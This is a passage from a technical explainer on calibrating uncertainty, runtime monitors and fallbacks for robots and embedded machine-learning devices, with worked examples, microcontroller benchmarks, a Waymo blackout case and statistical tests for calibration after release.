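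The second filter often intervened before the wax overheated, but its fallback left the pan on the hotplate because it had not learned that lifting the pan lowers the risk. Kim and colleagues then trained another filter to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. Using only the ordinary camera, this filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier than the filter with the infrared camera, and at more varied temperatures.

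In the second task, the arm had to tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice without spilling any. The camera could show a spill but not whether one was coming. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had put the probability of failure below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

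Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to correct for the camera-only model's tendency to underestimate spill risk, with a target of 12% missed spills. With the new threshold, the arm fell back whenever the predicted probability of a spill reached 2%, compared with 24% for the model with touch.

| Bottle | Sensors | Poured | Fell back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Camera | 14% | 86% |
| Full | Camera and touch | 14% | 86% |
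| Empty | Camera | 18% | 82% |
| Empty | Camera and touch | 60% | 40% |

Calibration made the two models equally safe with full bottles. But the camera-only model could hardly distinguish full bottles from empty ones, so it didn't pour from most of the empty ones either. Glass walls would pose the same problem for the robot. If its camera can't distinguish glass from open space, a stricter threshold would make the robot stop in open corridors too, whereas an ultrasonic sensor could detect the glass.

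### Letting a foundation model choose the fallback

A fixed list of responses can't fit every situation, so some researchers use foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, to interpret an anomaly and plan a reaction. For example, Seo and colleagues cite Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), who use large language models.

The time such a model takes to respond counts as switching time. If the robot's model takes 2 s, the robot travels 2 m at 1 m/s while it waits, and its stopping distance grows from 0.85 to 2.85 m. It would hit the glass before the model responded. A safer design brakes first and runs the model once the robot has stopped. The model could then select from behaviours the developers have already verified, such as turning round or calling a person.

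### False alarms and shared sensors

Frequent false alarms can make a cautious device useless. The single-image detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would stop the robot about 1,800 times per hour of driving. If each stop took 3 s, the robot would spend 90 minutes stopped for every hour it drove.

A fallback can also fail together with the function it replaces. Nesti and colleagues' rover uses the same laser scanner for the neural network, the safety monitor and the safe controller. If the scanner overestimates the distance to an obstacle, none of the three can correct the error. The team recommends a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one. They kept the camera out of the safety functions because its distance estimates are less accurate, which protects those functions from camera errors.

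The same applies to power supplies, maps and radio links. A robot that calls for help over a wireless network needs another fallback for places where the network is down.

### When many machines fall back at once

One person may be able to supervise many machines if the machines rarely need help at the same time. Suppose 100 robots share two operators, who can each answer one request a minute. If each robot requests help about once an hour, the operators can keep up. If the lights in the building go out and all 100 robots request help at once, the last one waits 50 minutes.

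Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of what its driverless taxis did. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote team to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the power cut caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

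According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the remote team advises the car on the safest action rather than driving it, and the car then normally proceeds by itself. A car that gets no answer could therefore be left standing in traffic.

Later evidence supports Waymo's explanation and shows how large the problem was. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. It also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's whole Bay Area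 fleet at more than 800 cars.

Some of the stops endangered other people. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's emergency hotline and spent long periods on hold. Waymo later told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

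Asking for confirmation was a reasonable precaution for one car at one dark junction. Waymo writes that it introduced the procedure early in its deployment and that the procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. It failed when hundreds of cars needed confirmation from the same people at once. The stalled cars also blocked one another, and Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that such blockages are hard to resolve if each car is treated as independent.

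Waymo's main remedy is to alert its cars to regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for help, but it relies on the cars judging more junctions correctly without it. The remedy also addresses only power cuts. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that such fleets can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operators.

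Extra operators would shorten the queue, but a car also needs a fallback for when no operator answers. It could pull over after waiting a set time, or avoid entering a junction when the queue is already long. Developers can test this by simulating the whole fleet with one shared cause of failure.

Stalled fleets are still a problem. After Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, San Francisco's mayor asked California for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

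## Can a small device afford to compute its uncertainty?

Almost any device can use a fixed conformal margin, which needs one stored number and one addition per forecast. Methods that run a network several times are often too slow or too large for a microcontroller, a single chip with a simple processor and at most a few megabytes of memory.

### Counting passes through the network

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the robot's timing model takes 1 ms per pass (one run of the network on one input). The scheduler needs a forecast for each of three clock speeds. If forecasting starts when the image arrives, it uses part of the detector's 50 ms.

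| Method | Passes per forecast | Time for three forecasts | Left for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conformal margin | 1 | 3 ms | 47 ms |
| Evidential regression | 1 | 3 ms | 47 ms |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 15 ms | 35 ms |
| Dropout sampling, 20 samples | 20 | 60 ms | None |

With the 10 ms margin, the medium speed's upper bound of 46 ms fits into 47 ms, but even the high speed's bound of 39 ms exceeds 35 ms. For the medium speed to fit into 35 ms, the ensemble would have to lower its bound by 11 ms, which is more than the whole margin.

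An ensemble of five also stores five sets of weights, compared with one for dropout sampling. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out that developers can add dropout sampling to a finished network, but the method often underestimates the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

Running several copies of a very small model adds little delay. MPORA's models of 3 to 8 KB predict in about a microsecond, so five copies would take about 5 µs. Five copies of GraphPerf-RT's 12.4 MB network, at 2 to 7 ms each, would take 10 to 35 ms.

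### Measured costs

*QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) timed a network that recognises spoken keywords on two microcontrollers. *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021) timed OOD detectors for camera images on a Raspberry Pi, and *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2024) did the same on a Jetson Nano. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) timed a much larger network that predicts the risks of 16 possible robot actions.

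| Hardware | Program | Time | Memory | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microcontrollers** | | | | |
| STM32L432KC | Keyword network alone | 161 ms | 85 KB | 4.0 mJ |
| STM32L432KC | With QUTE | 173 ms | 93 KB | 4.3 mJ |
| STM32L432KC | Ensemble of two | 321 ms | 111 KB | 8.0 mJ |
| STM32L432KC | Early-exit ensemble | 376 ms | 158 KB | 9.4 mJ |
| STM32F767ZI | Keyword network alone | 23 ms | 295 KB | 6.5 mJ |
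| STM32F767ZI | Ensemble of two | 45 ms | 322 KB | 12.9 mJ |
| **Linux-class boards** | | | | |
| Raspberry Pi 3B+ | OOD detector | 542 ms | – | – |
| Jetson Nano | OOD detector, 8-bit | 56 ms | 18 MB | – |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Risk of 16 actions | 590 ms | 9.4 GB | 28 J |
| **Server** | | | | |
| RTX 4090 over a local network | Risk of 16 actions | 165 ms | 11.2 GB | 51 J |

The energy figures are the listed power multiplied by the time, so they are only estimates. Memory means program size on the microcontrollers, model size on the Jetson Nano, and peak graphics memory in the last two rows.

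On both microcontrollers, an ensemble of two networks took twice as long to run as a single network. It added only about 27 KB, presumably because the two networks share most of the program code. The same kind of ensemble, built from a larger image-classification network, exceeded the smaller chip's memory by 1.9 KB.

*UfM* (2026) reports similar proportions for networks that estimate depth from images on a Jetson Orin AGX. With an ensemble of ten, estimating uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the time, energy and memory, as expected if nine of the ten copies serve only that purpose. A single network that also predicts its own noise used the least energy and memory, but its uncertainty estimates were worse.

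### Uncertainty on microcontrollers

An early exit is a small classifier attached partway through a network, so it makes a prediction before the later layers run. An early-exit ensemble averages the predictions that a single pass produces at several depths.

Ghanathe and Wilton had another reason to use early exits. They trained networks with one to four blocks of layers on the same images. The four-block network was the most accurate on clean images, but on corrupted ones its average confidence differed from its accuracy by about 43 percentage points, compared with 25 to 28 for the others. An early exit uses only part of the network, so it may avoid some of this overconfidence.

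Early layers provide weak features, so early exits need extra layers to classify well. These extra layers added 397,000 parameters to one image network. QUTE adds only 8,200 because it uses the early exits only during training. Before each batch of training images, it copies weights from the early exits into small classifiers at the end of the network. The finished program contains only the network and these classifiers, and it averages the classifiers' answers.

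On the smaller chip, QUTE increased the keyword network's running time by 8% and the image network's by 2%. Ghanathe and Wilton report that on the larger chip, QUTE is 31% faster on average than an early-exit ensemble. It is 53% faster on keywords and 9% faster on images.

A device may not need even this much, because its network's ordinary confidence may already separate wrong answers from right ones well enough. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the keyword network, ordinary confidence reached 0.90 and QUTE reached 0.91. The gain was much larger on handwritten digits, from 0.75 to 0.87. Developers should therefore test the existing confidence score before adding anything.

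*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2025) looks for unusual activity inside the network instead of comparing answers. At two or three layers, a tiny predictor uses the previous layer's output to predict the mean μ and spread σ of each value a in the current layer. The score is the average of ((a − μ)/σ)² over these values. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.5, an actual value of 2.5 contributes 1, while a value of 4 contributes 16. The method adds a few tens of kilobytes and about 2% more multiplications. The paper reports programs 40 to 60% smaller and 25 to 35% faster than early-exit designs and ensembles, but this comparison doesn't show how much larger or slower the program is than one with no monitor.

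In *TCUQ* (2025), Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues estimate a network's uncertainty from its recent outputs. The device stores the last 16 to 20 outputs and computes a score that rises when the network's answers or internal features change quickly. It declines to answer when the score is among the highest recent scores, for example the top 5%.

The device can adjust this threshold during operation without knowing the correct answers, but the threshold controls only how often the device declines to answer, so the error rate among its answers can still rise. If every image becomes harder, the threshold rises too, and the device soon goes back to declining only 5% of them. A robot could also drive towards a glass wall without noticing it, because the scene may look steady.

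### A detector that finished too late

In 2021, Yuhas and colleagues gave a Duckiebot, a small robot car for teaching and research, an OOD detector based on a variational autoencoder. This kind of autoencoder compresses an image into probability distributions, where an ordinary one produces single numbers. Training pulls these distributions towards a standard normal distribution, and the detector scores a new image by how far its distributions lie from the standard normal.

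The team placed each of four obstacles 70 cm in front of the car ten times. The car stopped in time in 35 of the 40 runs (87.5%). With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 95%.

In all five collisions, the car had captured an image with a score high enough to trigger an alarm, but the detector finished processing it only after the impact. The median check took 542 ms (the paper gives the unit as seconds, evidently by mistake). The last two checks before each collision took between 0.62 and 1.33 s. The car's version of Linux gave no timing guarantees.

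An obstacle that appears just after a check has started cannot be detected until the next check finishes. The two checks together took up to 2.5 s. The software avoided further delay by dropping old images and always processing the newest one. The camera delivered 30 images a second, so a queue would have delayed each result more than the last.

The success rate also depends on a very sensitive threshold. The team set it at the 80th percentile of scores for familiar images, so about one familiar image in five would cause an alarm. The detector made about seven checks per run. If false alarms were independent, a detector that could not recognise obstacles at all would still raise at least one alarm in 79% of runs. Of the 35 successful stops, 20 were within 20 cm of the obstacle and only two were more than 60 cm away, which suggests that the detector did react to the obstacle. But every run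 had an obstacle, so the experiment does not show how often the car would stop on an empty road.

### Making the detector faster

Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, then developed a procedure for making a detector meet a time limit. It searches for a suitable image size and format, chooses the numerical precision, and tests different ways of dividing the program into processes. On the original type of detector, it cut response time by 37.5% but also lowered AUROC by 3.5%. The reductions were 51.2% and 0.7% on a detector that analyses motion between images.

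Some changes that should have sped up the first detector did not. On the Jetson's graphics chip, it usually ran slower with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, probably because converting the numbers took time. Splitting it into several processes also slowed its response on all the hardware tested.

An average score can look acceptable even when detection fails for one condition. With colour images of 26 × 26 pixels, AUROC was 0.82 for unusual brightness but 0.5 for rain, which is no better than chance. Yuhas and colleagues therefore combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which gives low values more weight than an ordinary average does.

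Bansal and colleagues later added pruning, which sets unimportant weights to zero, and distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. They also used quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Using 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers shrank the first detector from 67 to 18 MB. Their best version ran 38% faster with an AUROC 1% lower. But the original was a weak baseline, because it wrongly flagged 25% of familiar images while catching 95.5% of unusually bright ones. Both design procedures also need examples of unfamiliar images, so they may remove what the detector needs to catch kinds missing from those examples.

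### Why calibration must be repeated

AUROC can stay the same when a threshold stops working. Bansal and colleagues found that pruning raised the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images by similar proportions, so their order hardly changed. Suppose the robot's familiar images score below 12, its unfamiliar ones score around 20, and the alarm threshold is 12. If compression doubles every score, AUROC is unchanged, but a familiar image that used to score 8 now scores 16 and sets off the alarm. Recalculating the threshold from the compressed network's scores on the calibration images would raise it to 24.

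Quantisation can also cut off extreme values, because developers often choose the range of the 8-bit numbers from familiar data. Suppose the largest predicted spread in that data was 6 ms. At a trade fair the original network might predict 12 ms, but the quantised one can output at most 6 ms. With the earlier multiplier of 2.5, the margin is then 15 ms instead of 30 ms. A forecast of 30 ms therefore passes the check against the 50 ms deadline with a total of 45 ms, when the total should be 60 ms and fail. Recalibrating on familiar data would not reveal this error, so developers also need to test unusual inputs.

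Moving a detector to another chip may require a different network. Yuhas and colleagues' first detector used an activation function that the Coral accelerator did not support. The replacement function could not produce negative numbers, but the detector had to output the logarithm of a variance, which is often negative. The detector lost the internal structure it needed, and the team restored it by retraining the detector to output the variance itself.

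Yuhas and colleagues recomputed the conformal calibration scores for the 8-bit versions. The combined AUROC of the smallest version of the first detector rose from 0.802 to 0.817, while that of the smallest motion detector fell from 0.942 to 0.904, so the effect of quantisation varies between detectors. The team did not report results with the old calibration scores or the change in false alarms, so the experiment does not show how much harm an outdated threshold would do.

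Compilation can change rounding and the order of operations, so developers should calibrate the final program on the chip that will run it. Recalibrating an image score with 199 stored images takes about 10 s at 50 ms per check. Recalibrating a run-time margin requires new measurements, because a different compiler or chip changes the run times. These measurements have to cover the usual range of temperatures and competing programs.

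### Checking every third image

A monitor must also meet a deadline, which depends on how far the robot can see and how quickly it can stop. In the glass-wall example, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.25 m of the available 1.5 m to brake, which leaves at most 1.25 s for detection and switching.

Checking one image takes up to 50 ms. At ten images a second, the monitor keeps a processor core busy half the time. Checking only every third image reduces this to a sixth of the time, but the robot then waits up to 300 ms for each check instead of 100 ms. Switching to the brakes takes another 50 ms.

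| Images checked | Suspicious images needed | Processor time per second | Time before braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every one | 5 | 500 ms | 0.60 s | 0.85 m |
| Every third | 5 | 167 ms | 1.60 s | 1.85 m |
| Every third | 2 | 167 ms | 0.70 s | 0.95 m |
| Every third, then every one after a suspicious image | 5 | about 170 ms in familiar scenes | 0.80 s | 1.05 m |

If the alarm still needs five suspicious images, a robot that checks only every third image will hit the glass. Requiring only two lets the robot stop in time, but a 5% false-alarm rate per image would then cause about 30 false stops an hour, even if the errors were independent.

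The last option keeps the five-image rule and saves about two thirds of the computation in familiar scenes. But the scheduler must reserve enough time to check every image, because the monitor has to run at the full rate when something looks wrong.

### When the monitor finishes late

A controller should not have to wait for a late monitor. In Zhong and colleagues' design, a learned model ranks possible actions by risk and progress, while a separate program takes 14 ms to check each action against fixed rules, such as one for stopping distance. If the ranking is too old or the network connection fails, the robot continues using the fixed check alone.

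In simulation, a robot with neither the fixed check nor the ranking collided in 18% of episodes. The fixed check alone reduced this to 4%. Adding the ranking reduced it to 3%, but this further drop could be due to chance. Removing the ranking mainly lowered task completion, from 62% to 55%.

However, the reported delays are inconsistent with the reported timeouts. With the server, 1% of decisions took at least 310 ms, yet the paper states that only 0.4% exceeded the 300 ms limit. On the robot's own board, the median decision took 590 ms, but the paper lists no timeouts. The limit may apply only to network delays. The 16 actions, at 31 ms each, account for most of the board's computing time, so ranking fewer actions would directly reduce the delay.

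The robot in the glass-wall example has no second check that recognises glass. If its monitor is late, the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the road ahead is clear, so the robot should treat a missing result as a warning. When the robot checks every image, each missed check adds 10 cm to its stopping distance of 0.85 m. It can miss six checks before the distance exceeds 1.5 m, so a timer could slow it down after two or three. The timer has to keep working if the monitor's program hangs, which is one reason to isolate the timer along with the safety controller.

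The robot should brake even when an alarm arrives late, because the obstacle may still be ahead. Before speeding up again, it should wait for a normal result from a recent image, since a late result describes an old one.

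## How can calibration be tested before and after release?

Developers can test calibration by counting how often the true value falls outside the predicted bound on new cases and comparing that count with the range expected by chance from a calibrated model. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) turns this comparison into a pass-or-fail test. Valentin argues that a specification needs such a test, whereas most machine-learning research reports a score that someone must interpret.

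### Counting misses

If a bound has coverage λ and the N test cases are independent, the number of cases inside the bound follows a binomial distribution with mean Nλ and standard deviation √(Nλ(1 − λ)). For 1,000 cases and 95% coverage, the mean is 950 and the standard deviation is 6.9.

The bound fails the test if its count is so low that a calibrated bound would do as badly less than 5% of the time. Here, that means a count of 937 or lower (63 or more misses), which a calibrated bound would produce about 4% of the time.

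A bound with less than 95% coverage can still pass. One with 94% coverage passes about 64% of the time, and one with 93% coverage about 18%. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95%, the developers would need no more than 38 misses. A result of 39 to 62 misses is compatible with 95% coverage but doesn't establish it.

With only 50 cases, the bound fails the test if it misses six or more times. A bound that misses in 10% of cases instead of the stated 5% still passes 62% of the time. Even zero misses would show only that the miss rate is below 5.8%, so 50 cases are too few to establish 95% coverage.

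### Testing all coverage levels at once

A scheduler may use several coverage levels, such as 95% normally and 99% after a late result. Testing each level separately makes a calibrated model more likely to fail at least one test, because each test can give a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate to at most 5% by dividing that 5% among the tests, but it makes real calibration errors harder to detect.

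Valentin's alternative uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the model gave to values no larger than the actual one. Suppose the robot's timing model predicts a normal distribution with a mean of 44 ms and a standard deviation of 3 ms (invented figures, like all those for the robot). If the run takes 47 ms, the PIT value is 0.84. Over many runs of a calibrated model, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near both ends indicate overconfidence, too many in the middle indicate excessive caution, and a steady rise or fall in frequency from 0 to 1 indicates bias.

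The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between a probability level and the share of PIT values below it. At 5% significance, the model fails if this gap exceeds √(ln(2/0.05)/(2N)), or 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 cases. Valentin recommends counting for conformal methods, because a conformal bound has no full predicted distribution and therefore no PIT value.

### Rejecting only overconfidence

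Because intervals that are too narrow are dangerous, while overly wide ones waste capacity, Valentin uses a one-sided test. It fails a model only if the coverage of its central intervals falls too far below the stated level. Valentin first folds each PIT value u into v = |2u − 1|. For example, u = 0.84 becomes v = 0.68, which means the central 68% interval just reaches the actual run time. For N = 1,000 cases, the permitted shortfall in coverage is √(ln(1/0.05)/(2N)), or 3.9 percentage points.

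This shortfall is the same at every level, so a 95% interval could miss 8.9% of cases and still pass. A test that counts misses only at the 95% level would fail the interval if it missed 6.3%.

The folded test is also not very sensitive to bias. Valentin considers this desirable when only the width of the intervals matters, but it is a problem for an upper bound. If the robot's forecasts are 1 ms too low on average, 9.5% of runs exceed its 95% upper bound, but the coverage of central intervals falls by less than three percentage points at every level, so the folded test would often pass this model. The developers can avoid this by counting how many runs exceed the upper bound or by applying the one-sided test to the unfolded PIT values.

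### Tolerating harmless deviations

With enough data, any imperfect model fails an exact test. With 100,000 cases, a bound with true coverage of 94.8% fails about nine times in ten, although the difference may not matter in practice.

Valentin's remedy is a tolerance band, typically of 1 to 5 percentage points. With a 2-point tolerance, the test compares the count with 93% coverage, and the threshold for 1,000 cases drops from 937 to about 915.

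The same two-point band is more permissive at higher coverage. It lets a 95% bound miss 7% of the time instead of the stated 5%, which is 40% more often, but it lets a 99% bound miss 3% of the time instead of 1%, which is three times as often. Most of the error in HiDVFS's 99% bounds would fall within such a band. A limit on the ratio of actual to stated misses would suit high coverage levels better.

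### A year of weather forecasts

Valentin applied these tests to 365 forecasts of the next day's highest temperature at one weather station in 2016. A simple regression on the previous 30 days gave a normal distribution for each day, and the standard deviations averaged 3.2 °C.

| Test | No tolerance | Tolerance of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Counting at 18 levels, overconfidence only | Fail | Pass |
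| Folded PIT, overconfidence only | Pass | Pass |
| Unfolded PIT, any deviation | Fail | Fail |

Valentin attributes the failures in the last row to a small bias in the forecasts. He thinks a forecaster could use that result to justify retraining the model, while a safety engineer could cite the folded test as evidence that the intervals are wide enough.

The evidence is weaker for the safety engineer, because the shortfalls that counting found were at several high coverage levels, which matter most for safety. With 365 cases, the folded test allows a shortfall of 6.4 points, so a 95% interval that missed 11% of days could pass. Developers should therefore choose the test and the tolerance before they see the results, so that they cannot just report whichever combination passes.

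### How many cases does a rare failure need?

If a device fails with probability p in each case, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, developers need 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 2,995 cases without a failure, or roughly 3/p. If one failure occurs, they need about 4,740 cases in total.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good devices. A device that fails once in 2,000 cases comfortably meets the requirement, but it would fail the 2,995-case test 78% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore limits both wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, and considers a device whose true failure rate is half the permitted rate. To give such a device a 90% chance of passing, developers would need to test about 25,500 cases and accept up to 17 failures.

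*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that an estimated failure rate of 0.003 does not by itself show that the true rate is above 0.001. If the true rate were 0.001, three or more failures in 1,000 cases would occur about 8% of the time, but 30 or more in 10,000 would almost never occur.

### Why successive frames are not independent cases

The robot could record 3,000 runs in five minutes, but they would not count as 3,000 independent cases, because slow runs tend to cluster.

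*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses a standard approximation for such data. If the correlation between neighbouring observations is ρ and falls off steadily with distance, N observations carry about as much information as

N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the robot's 3,000 runs are worth about 333, and it needs 27,000 runs, or 45 minutes, to replace 3,000 independent ones. For correlations that fade over τ runs, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives about N/(2τ). If τ is 50 runs, or five seconds, the 3,000 runs are worth only 30.

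These formulas describe the precision of an average, so they are only a rough guide for rare failures. They also can't account for conditions that never changed during the recording, so a forty-five-minute recording in one corridor provides no evidence about other corridors.

Whether errors repeat from frame to frame depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for the perception of automated cars, treats position errors caused by rain as independent of each other once it is known to be raining. A problem caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface continues across frames.

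How long an error lasts can matter more than how often errors occur. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car with an imperfect detector followed another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle more often stopped helping once it was detected about 75% of the time, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much stronger effect on collisions. Developers should therefore report the longest run of misses as well as the miss rate.

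### Splitting the data by what will be new

The test data should differ from the training and calibration data in the same way that operational data will. For example, if a robot will enter new buildings, all recordings from any one building should go into only one of the training, calibration and test sets.

| New in operation | What to keep together |
|---|---|
| Programs | All runs of one program |
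| Devices | All recordings from one device |
| Sites | All recordings from one building |
| Seasons | Whole seasons, with the latest one reserved for testing |

Splitting the data by randomly chosen rows would put nearly identical runs on both sides. This mistake made OmniPilot's first intervals too narrow.

A grouped split also shows how little evidence there is about new groups. If the bound works in all five buildings that the developers reserved for testing, it could still fail in up to 45% of all buildings, at 95% confidence, however many runs they recorded in those five.

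### Coverage by group and width

An average can hide failures in the cases that matter most, such as some of MPORA's longest runs. The developers should therefore set a coverage requirement for each important group, including crowded scenes, hot chips and each clock speed. If they test ten groups, the Bonferroni correction limits each group's false-failure rate to 0.5%. A group of 100 cases then fails at 12 misses, compared with 10 without the correction.

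The developers have to define the slowest cases by something known before the run, such as the predicted time or the number of people in view. If they select runs by their actual times, even a calibrated bound looks miscalibrated, because runs that exceed their bounds tend to be slow. For the slowest actual runs, they can report how much each exceeded its bound.

Valentin suggests grouping cases by predicted uncertainty as well. A model may be too confident when its predicted uncertainty is low and too cautious when it is high, and the two errors can cancel out in the average. The weather forecasts passed in all three groups, but with about 122 days in each, the test would have detected only a large error.

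Dangerous cases are often rare, so developers may include a larger share of them in tests than the system would meet in operation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* corrects for this by weighting the results by how often each class is expected to occur. The robot's miss rate is 17% in tests where half the scenes are crowded, but the weighted estimate would be 5% for a site where only a tenth are.

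A test that rejects only overconfidence also needs a limit on interval width. GraphPerf-RT's intervals would easily pass a test without that limit, although they are probably too wide for a scheduler to use. For the robot, a useful requirement would be a minimum share of images for which at least one clock speed passes the admission rule.

### Checking after every run

After release, the developers want an alarm as soon as there is enough evidence of a problem. They can't simply repeat the counting test after every run, because even a calibrated bound would eventually fail the test by chance.

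An e-value solves this. It is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the bound is calibrated, like the stake that the unfamiliarity detector multiplied after each frame. Valentin multiplies the stake by

- a/λ after a run within the bound
- (1 − a)/(1 − λ) after a miss

where λ is the stated coverage and a is a lower coverage that the monitor should detect. With λ = 95% and a = 90%, a success multiplies the stake by 0.947 and a miss doubles it. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20, the probability that a calibrated bound ever triggers one is at most 5%.

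The choice of a determines which problems the monitor can find:

| True miss rate | What the stake typically does | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Shrinks | – |
| 7% | Shrinks slowly, with large swings | Unpredictable |
| 10% | Grows | About 145 runs (14.5 s) |
| 32% | Grows quickly | About 16 runs (1.6 s) |

At a miss rate of 7%, random swings would take the stake from 1 to 20 at some point in about 70% of cases, but in the rest the robot's monitor would never raise an alarm. Averaging several stakes with different values of a is also valid and would cover more cases.

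The 5% limit assumes that each run has at least 95% coverage given everything that happened before it. A conformal bound that misses 32% of crowded scenes violates this assumption even if its average coverage is 95%. An alarm in a crowd correctly shows that the bound is unreliable there, but it doesn't show that average coverage is below 95%.

The monitor reacts slowly after a long series of calibrated runs. After 1,000 such runs, the stake has typically shrunk to less than a ten-millionth of its starting value, so detecting a rise in the miss rate to 10% takes about 950 runs instead of 145. Restarting the stake at regular intervals limits this delay, but each restart adds a false-alarm risk of up to 5%.

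*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) develops such tests for weather forecasts, and *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies them to economics. Forecasters in both fields often predict several steps ahead. The forecast periods then overlap, so the evidence has to be combined differently and the threshold is higher. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives the threshold for forecasts k steps ahead as e × ln(k)/α, where e is 2.718 and α is the accepted false-alarm rate. For forecasts five runs ahead, the robot would need a stake of about 87 instead of 20.

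### A robot that misjudges its position

Valentin's second demonstration monitors a robot that estimates its position from noisy measurements of its distance to beacons. A particle filter represents the estimate as 500 possible positions. The robot drifts slightly as it moves, but the filter's motion model omits this drift, so the filter can become overconfident.

At each step, the monitor picks a random direction, checks whether the robot's true position along it lies within the cloud's central 90% interval, and then updates the stake. Valentin ran the test 20 times for each amount of drift, with 500 steps per run.

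| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | – |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | About 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | About 143 |

The monitor responds sooner and more often as the drift increases, which Valentin considers suitable for a safety argument. But even at twice the baseline, it raised no alarm in 11 of 20 runs. The monitor checks random directions, which dilutes an error that lies mainly in one direction. Valentin expects a monitor aimed at the drift to react earlier. The monitor also needs the robot's true position, which a robot in service often can't measure.

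### Outcomes that nobody sees

Once a fallback takes over, nobody learns what the rejected action would have done. For example, if the robot switches its detector from the normal medium speed to high speed when the monitor flags the forecast as unreliable, nobody sees what would have happened at medium speed.

| | Images | Runs above the medium-speed bound | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at medium speed | 900 | 27 | 3% |
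| Switched to high speed | 100 | 40 (never observed) | 40% |
| All images | 1,000 | 67 | 6.7% |

The log's miss rate of 3% is correct for the runs at medium speed, but the developers might conclude from it that they can shrink the margin or remove the monitor. The log also can't show that 60 of the 100 switches were unnecessary.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in lending, where a bank sees repayments only from people whose loans it approved. In one of its theoretical examples, the decision-maker can observe only positive outcomes.

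Missing outcomes can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022), the outcomes of the easiest cases were the most likely to be missing, and the model's measured ability to separate patients fell by up to 20%. Fallbacks usually have the opposite effect because they remove the difficult cases.

### Shadow runs and occasional trials

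In shadow execution, the device computes the rejected prediction but does not act on it. If the robot slows down because it has rejected its obstacle detector's prediction, it can store that prediction and compare it with what it finds when it reaches the spot. The software has to match stored predictions with later outcomes, as *DEPLOYR* (2023) does for models in hospitals.

Shadow execution adds no physical risk as long as it leaves enough computing time for the fallback. But it can't measure the run time at medium chip speed while the chip is running at high speed. Once parked, the robot could process the image again at medium chip speed, but the chip temperature and the other running programs would be different. A shadow run also doesn't show how people would have reacted if the robot had kept moving.

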